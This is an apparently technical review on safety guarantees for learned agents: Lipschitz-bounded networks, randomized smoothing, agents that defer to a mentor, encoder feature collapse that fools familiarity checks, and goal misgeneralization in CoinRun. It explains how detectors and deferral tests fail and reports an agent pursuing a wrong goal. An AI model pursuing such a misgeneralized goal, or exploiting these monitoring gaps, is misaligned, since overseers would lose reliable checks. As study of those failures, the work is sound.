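Repeating a question measures how random a model's answers are, while varying the question measures how sensitive they are to the input. Suppose model A has a 97% chance of being right on each try, whatever the question. Model B always gives the same answer to the same question, and it gets 16 of the 544 questions wrong, each in a different family. Both score about 97% on single tries, and both get all four questions in a family right about 88% of the time. But when each question is asked four times, A is right every time on only 89% of questions, compared with 97% for B.

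The difference matters for safety because the two faults need different remedies. If A answers three times and takes the majority, its accuracy rises to 99.7%. B gains nothing from this because its errors depend on the question. A score that requires consistency across both repeats and variants is not enough alone to tell which kind of model produced it.

The exam also doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Some variants may also change the correct answer, so a model can fail by reacting too little as well as too much. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

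### Penalties on action changes

One way to make a policy smoother is to penalise it during training for acting differently in nearby situations x and x′. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(x)-\pi(x')\|,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes typical behaviour smoother, but it guarantees nothing at any radius, because the penalty is an average over the pairs that training happens to use.

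A penalty on the average change in action can act mainly on the wrong part of a policy, as the steering example shows. Suppose the switching rule has a faulty band of width 0.001, and the penalty compares positions 0.01 apart. The harmless switch at the centre line changes the action by 2 and affects 0.5% of the pairs, so it adds 0.01 to the average. The fatal band changes the action by 1.3 and affects 0.1% of the pairs, so it adds 0.0013. The penalty therefore weights the harmless switch nearly eight times as heavily as the fault. If it makes the steering continuous, the vehicle will crash near the centre.

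*HG2P* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead penalises how steeply the agent's estimate of long-run reward changes with the situation and the goal. Together with a change in how the agent plans, this made learning more stable and efficient in simulated navigation and robot tasks, so a smoothness penalty need not lower performance. But this penalty doesn't bound how much the agent's actions change.

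### Layers with bounded norms

A designer can instead limit the norm of every layer throughout training, which gives a bound for all inputs, including those nobody has tested. Suppose the top action leads every other action by at least m in score, and the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. Then no change to the input smaller than

$$r=\frac{m}{K}$$

can alter the choice. For one of Syed and Hu's digit networks, the bound of 17.3 on the whole output gives K of at most √2 × 17.3, or about 24.5. A lead of 5 would then protect the answer against any change of less than 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the same as changing one pixel by a fifth of its range.

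On small tasks, a network can have a much smaller Lipschitz bound with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two simple image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. For the same lead of the top class over the runner-up, the guaranteed radius is about 500 times larger for the first classifier. The first was also more accurate on images with small adversarial changes, but on unaltered images it gave the correct class a lower probability on average.

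On a larger task, keeping the bound low greatly reduced accuracy. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39% for an ordinary network. To match the ordinary network, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. In practice, this network behaved far less extremely than its bound allowed. In one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary network.

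A small constant does not by itself enlarge the guaranteed radius. Dividing all the outputs of the second transformer by 10^264 would lower its bound to 1 without changing which word scores highest, but it would shrink every lead by the same factor, so the radius would be as tiny as before. Achieving a large lead relative to the slope is what reduces accuracy.

### Training on difficult cases

Adversarial training takes inputs on which the network fails and adds them to its training data. Like a penalty, it gives no guaranteed radius. In the Go experiments it worked well against opponents the program had already played and poorly against new ones. It also required a lot of computation, since finding new weaknesses took 18 times as much as training the program to resist them.

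A milder version trains on varied inputs rather than worst-case ones. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with typos, rewordings, redundant tools and misleading tool information. Its accuracy on unaltered tasks was 64%, matching an ordinarily trained model to within the test's error. The training was useful, but it removed only about 27% of the loss from misleading information and about the same share of the loss from temporary tool failures, which had not occurred in training.

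### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing, one of the certification methods that Luo and colleagues survey, works without knowing the network's Lipschitz constant. The agent adds random noise to its input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the action that the network chooses most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and p is the probability of the most frequent action, the vote cannot change within a distance of

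$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and p is above a half.

With σ = 0.1, this method repairs the faulty steering controller. At x = 0.3, only about 0.4% of the noisy positions fall in the band where the controller steers into the obstacle. About 0.1% fall to the left of the centre line, and on the other 99.5% the controller steers hard right. Hard right therefore wins the vote, and it also wins at every position within a radius of about 0.25 around x = 0.3. Near the centre line p approaches a half and the radius shrinks to zero, but both moves are safe there. The agent must follow the vote because averaging the actions would again cause a crash at the centre.

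The agent has to estimate p. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same action, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.25. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius is only about 0.32. Each certified decision therefore takes a thousand or more runs of the network, and the network may be less accurate on noisy inputs. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the inputs harder to recognise, which lowers p.

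### Reactions that the task needs

Voting removes the fault because the band is narrow, so it would also remove a correct reaction of the same width. If the vehicle had to make a different move between x = 0.2995 and x = 0.3005 to avoid a second obstacle, voting would still select hard right.

This objection applies to every guarantee that an action will stay the same within some radius. If two situations a distance d apart require different actions, the guaranteed radii around them cannot add up to more than d unless the agent gets one of them wrong. For example, an agent that reviews commands before they run should approve `rm *.log` and stop `rm * .log`. A guarantee that its decision stays the same under any one-character change would force it to approve both or stop both.

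How smooth a policy can safely be therefore depends on the hazard. The safest action at a state stays the safest within Rachelson and Lagoudakis's radius of Δ/(2L_h), where Δ is its margin over the other actions, so a policy can hold that action fixed there without losing safety. Raising L_h from 2 to 200 in the earlier example would shrink this radius from 0.05 to 0.0005, and a policy that is constant over larger distances may miss a change in which action is safest.

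## When a network also judges which situations are similar

The guarantee for agents that ask for help holds even for a jagged policy because the familiarity test checks each proposal against the mentor's nearby answers. That test needs exact distances between situations. A robot that sees through a camera has no list of speeds and positions to compare, so in practice it would use an encoder φ, a neural network that turns each observation into a list of numbers called features. It would count a situation as familiar if its features are close to those of an earlier one. The guarantee then does depend on the shape of a network, though the condition on the encoder differs from the usual one.

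### How an encoder weakens the bound

Suppose local generalization holds with constant L in the true encoding, and φ keeps at least a fraction c of every distance:

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|\ge c\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The true distance is then at most the feature distance divided by c, so

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\le \frac{L}{c}\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|.$$

Local generalization therefore also holds in the learned encoding, with constant L/c. If the agent applies its threshold ε to feature distances, a mistake can raise the hazard by as much as Lε/c instead of Lε.

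In the earlier million-step example, about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 catastrophes, gave a bound of 0.03 added catastrophes. With c = 0.01, each mistake can add up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and the bound rises to about 3. The bound no longer rules out a guaranteed catastrophe, even though neither the world nor the policy has changed.

If φ maps two situations to the same point, c is zero. Suppose the encoder in the steering example outputs only the vehicle's distance from the centre line, so φ(x) = |x|. The vehicle arrives at x = 0.9, and the learner wrongly proposes hard left. The memory contains a situation at x = −0.9 where the mentor steered left. The two situations have the same features, so the proposal passes the test, and the vehicle crashes with probability 0.8. With exact distances between situations, the agent would have asked for help.

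This encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is smooth by the usual standard. An encoder that gives every situation the same features is even smoother, with a constant of zero, but it would make every situation look familiar once the mentor had shown each action once. An upper limit on steepness can't prevent this, so the guarantee needs a lower limit, at least in directions that matter for the hazard.

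Not every difference matters. The smallest constant that works in the learned encoding is

$$L_\varphi=\sup\frac{|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|}{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|},$$

taken over pairs for which the numerator is positive. The numerator is zero whenever the mentor takes the same action in both situations, so the encoder can merge those at no cost. It must keep two situations apart if borrowing the mentor's action from one would be dangerous in the other.

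### Needless queries

An encoder that stretches distances is safe but, as with a hand-chosen encoding, leads to needless queries if the threshold stays the same. A designer who knows that the stretch or shrinkage is uniform can cancel it by changing the threshold. If φ shrinks all distances to a hundredth of their size, a threshold of 0.00001 restores the bound of 0.03 and needs no extra queries, because the whole range of situations has shrunk too. If φ instead shrinks distances to a hundredth on only 1% of the range, the agent still needs the threshold of 0.00001, but the other 99% of the range keeps its original size. With two actions, the agent could then make up to about 198,000 familiarity queries, a fifth of all steps.

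In general, suppose φ multiplies distances by a factor between c and C. To be sure that a match lies within a true distance of ε, the agent needs a threshold of cε. Two queries with the same answer can then be as close as cε/C, so in n dimensions the maximum number of queries grows by a factor of about (C/c)^n, which is 1,000 when C/c = 10 and n = 3.

Comparing raw images instead of learned features does not solve this problem. Suppose a game screen has 64 × 64 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. Moving a coin of 4 × 4 pixels changes at most 32 pixels by at most 1 each, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is at most √32, or about 5.7. Brightening the whole screen by 0.1 gives a distance of 6.4. An agent whose threshold is low enough that it asks for help when the coin moves would also ask for help whenever the screen brightens by this much.

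### Why trained networks merge situations

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps different inputs to almost the same features. Training often encourages this because differences between inputs of the same class don't help a classifier identify the class. Late in training, the features of each class tend to converge on a single point, a pattern known as neural collapse. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), training on a single domain produces a particularly severe form of collapse, in which the features vary in far fewer dimensions than the network has available.

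For an agent that copies a mentor, the classes are the mentor's actions. Merging all the training situations in which the mentor drives on is harmless in itself. The danger is that a new situation in which the mentor would brake may have features similar to those of the "drive on" cases.

The familiarity test cannot catch this error if it shares an encoder with the policy. If φ(x) = φ(x′), a policy that computes its action from the features proposes the same action in both situations. If that action was right in x′ and the memory contains the mentor's answer there, the test matches x to x′ at distance zero. The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by a small maximum harm per mistake, but here the fault that causes the mistake also removes the limit on its harm.

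Some training objectives reward collapse directly. Deep kernel learning, for example, attaches a Gaussian process to a network's features so that the model's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that the training objective includes a penalty that increases with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training points. Ignoring noise, the determinant for two points with similarity r is 1 − r², which falls from 0.19 at r = 0.9 to 0.002 at r = 0.999. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the points' features together.

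### Networks that preserve distances

The standard remedy is to require both limits at once, so that for some positive c and C

$$c\,\|x-x'\|\le\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|\le C\,\|x-x'\|.$$

A function that meets this condition is bi-Lipschitz. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call the lower limit sensitivity and the upper limit smoothness.

A common way to get both combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes x + g(x). Spectral normalization rescales the weight matrices during training to limit how much they can stretch distances. If g has a Lipschitz constant of α < 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs, so the block keeps at least a fraction 1 − α. It can also add at most a fraction α. For D blocks in a row, *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for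 Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the resulting limits as

$$c=(1-\alpha)^D,\qquad C=(1+\alpha)^D.$$

The lower limit comes from the residual connection. Spectral normalization by itself limits only stretching. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) makes this point about its own output layers.

The guaranteed c shrinks quickly with depth. For ten blocks and a threshold of 0.001 on feature distances, the million-step example gives:

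| α | Guaranteed c | Guaranteed C | Added catastrophes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10^−10 | 613 | 300 million |

These are worst cases, and a real network may preserve distances much better. But guaranteeing a useful c requires each block to stay close to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn.

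Practical networks often don't meet the condition. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the normalization limit to 3, roughly the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The formula for c requires α to be below 1, so it gives no guarantee here. They acknowledge that the steps in which their network reduces an image's resolution are not bi-Lipschitz either. The network turns an image of 3,072 numbers into 640 features, and any continuous function that does this for all possible inputs must give some different inputs the same features. Real images are only a small part of the possible inputs, so these collisions may not matter, but the constraint doesn't rule them out. Networks built entirely from reversible layers can guarantee both limits, but they use more memory and are harder to train.

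The result also depends on which distances the network preserves. For images, the constraint usually applies to distances measured by comparing images pixel by pixel, so even a network that preserved them perfectly would treat the brighter screen as a larger change than the moved coin.

### How well these networks detect unfamiliar inputs

Most tests use image classification. In one, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of house numbers. They measured how often a randomly chosen house number received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

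One deep kernel method scored 0.498 without the two-sided constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it, but the two versions also used different network architectures. An ordinary classifier with the same basic architecture as the constrained version scored 0.932, so the constraint probably accounts for much less of the gain than the first comparison suggests. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 0.967.

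A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.958 that flags 5% of familiar inputs misses about 21% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 0.99, it misses 5%. The bound for asking for help requires a limit that holds for every relevant pair of situations, and AUROC doesn't provide one because it is an average over test images.

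Distance-preserving networks have also helped decide which cases to hand to an expert. On a benchmark of about 750 records from an infant health programme, van Amersfoort and colleagues predicted how much each child would benefit from treatment and deferred 10% of the cases. The prediction error on the rest was 0.91 when they deferred cases at random and 0.48 when they deferred the most uncertain ones.

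More recent work suggests that the layer from which a detector takes its features can matter as much as spectral normalization. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) measured collapse at each layer by comparing the variation within classes to the total variation. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some intermediate layers kept enough variation while separating the classes well.

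They then tested whether networks trained on handwritten digits could recognise pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. A residual network scored 0.99 with or without spectral normalization. A network without residual connections scored 0.93 using its last features and 1.0 using earlier ones, with no retraining. Telling digits from clothing is easy, though, so these scores don't show that the method would detect a small but dangerous change.

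The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP, a distance-preserving method, among the strongest methods that use a single network. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines spectral normalization with an approximate Gaussian process. According to the review, SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble, with little more computation than one run. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), adding a training term that pulls each class's features together made detection worse, which supports the concern about collapse.

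### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a test of the same idea on an agent that acts, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin while avoiding monsters. During training, the coin is always at the far right. According to Plaut, the agent collects it about 95% of the time by the end of training. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent often runs or jumps past it and continues to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

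In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent they had trained on levels with the coin in random places. Each time the agent asked, the mentor chose its action for one step. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. They tested each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

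Five of the methods relied on the agent's action probabilities or the scores used to compute them. For example, the agent might ask for help when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. Two others used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One took the screen image as input, and the other took features from the agent's network.

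All seven methods did better than never asking. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five action-based methods and roughly tied with Deep SVDD. The agents that relied on action probabilities asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to hand over control. Both did far better than every other method, so timing could be much improved. The policy given the screen image handed over control on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's features did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It seemed to hand over control near ledges, where the mentor's jumps were useful, whether or not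 there was a coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all. If so, the encoder gives the same features to situations that differ only in where the coin is, even when the mentor would act differently in them. The evidence is indirect, because a policy might ignore information that the features do contain. A plausible cause is that heading right always led to the coin in training, so noticing the coin brought no extra reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

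Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline this time was a random choice, at the start of each level, of whether to ask. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based detector did no better than this baseline. Two simple rules did best: asking when the most likely action's probability falls below a threshold, and asking with a fixed small probability at every step.

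The second rule resembles the random baseline that did well in 2024. With a probability of 0.002 per step, the chance that an agent has asked for help is about 10% after 50 steps and 63% after 500. The rule therefore produces more requests in levels where the agent is stuck, without measuring similarity. The change in who keeps control may also explain why the probability threshold did so much better than in 2024. A mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin, while one step of help at the wall is of little use.

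Neither explanation is very reassuring where errors are permanent. Plaut notes that the timer works only because reaching the wall first is harmless in CoinRun, and suggests a version in which the wrong goal kills the agent. Plaut also says that all the methods were moderately successful at best. In the 2024 experiments, the agent did not learn from the help it received.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, which compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random did surprisingly well. Rules based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. When they trained policies for asking directly on the test tasks, policies with access to raw observations did better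 in 15 of the 19 environments than those using the agent's internal features or action probabilities alone. The experts were simulated, every request carried the same penalty, and the study left out environments where its method for choosing thresholds could not be set up properly.

### Whether detector scores measure distance

Plaut and colleagues suggest that detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than constructing a full encoding. Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors in effect compute similarity in a suitable metric space (a set of situations with consistent distances between them).

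Many detectors' scores are a poor match for a distance, because a distance compares two situations, while a score describes only one. Deep SVDD gives the same score to two inputs on opposite sides of its sphere, even though their features are far apart. A low score means that an input resembles the training data in general, not that the mentor took the proposed action in a similar situation, which is what the proof uses. Action probabilities are even less like a distance, because unless the agent retrains, they stay the same however often the mentor answers in that situation.

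A Gaussian process on the features comes closer. Suppose it has a prior variance of 1, a standard bell-shaped similarity function with length scale ℓ, no noise and one earlier query at feature distance d. Its variance at the new situation is

$$1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2},$$

which rises steadily with d, so a limit on the variance is also a limit on the distance. With more queries the two come apart. One query at a distance of 0.5ℓ gives a variance of 0.22, but two queries at that distance on opposite sides give 0.03, the same as a single query at about 0.18ℓ. The agent could therefore accept a situation as familiar although no earlier query is close enough for the proof. It would also need a separate model for each of the mentor's actions, so that a query with a different answer could not make the proposal look safe.

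Even an exact distance between features is useful only if the encoder has kept the relevant differences. Researchers could check this in CoinRun by comparing pairs of screens that differ only in the coin's position. If two such screens have nearly the same features but the mentor would act differently on them, the encoder fails this condition. Finding many well-separated pairs would be encouraging, but would not establish a lower bound on the distance between features for untested pairs.
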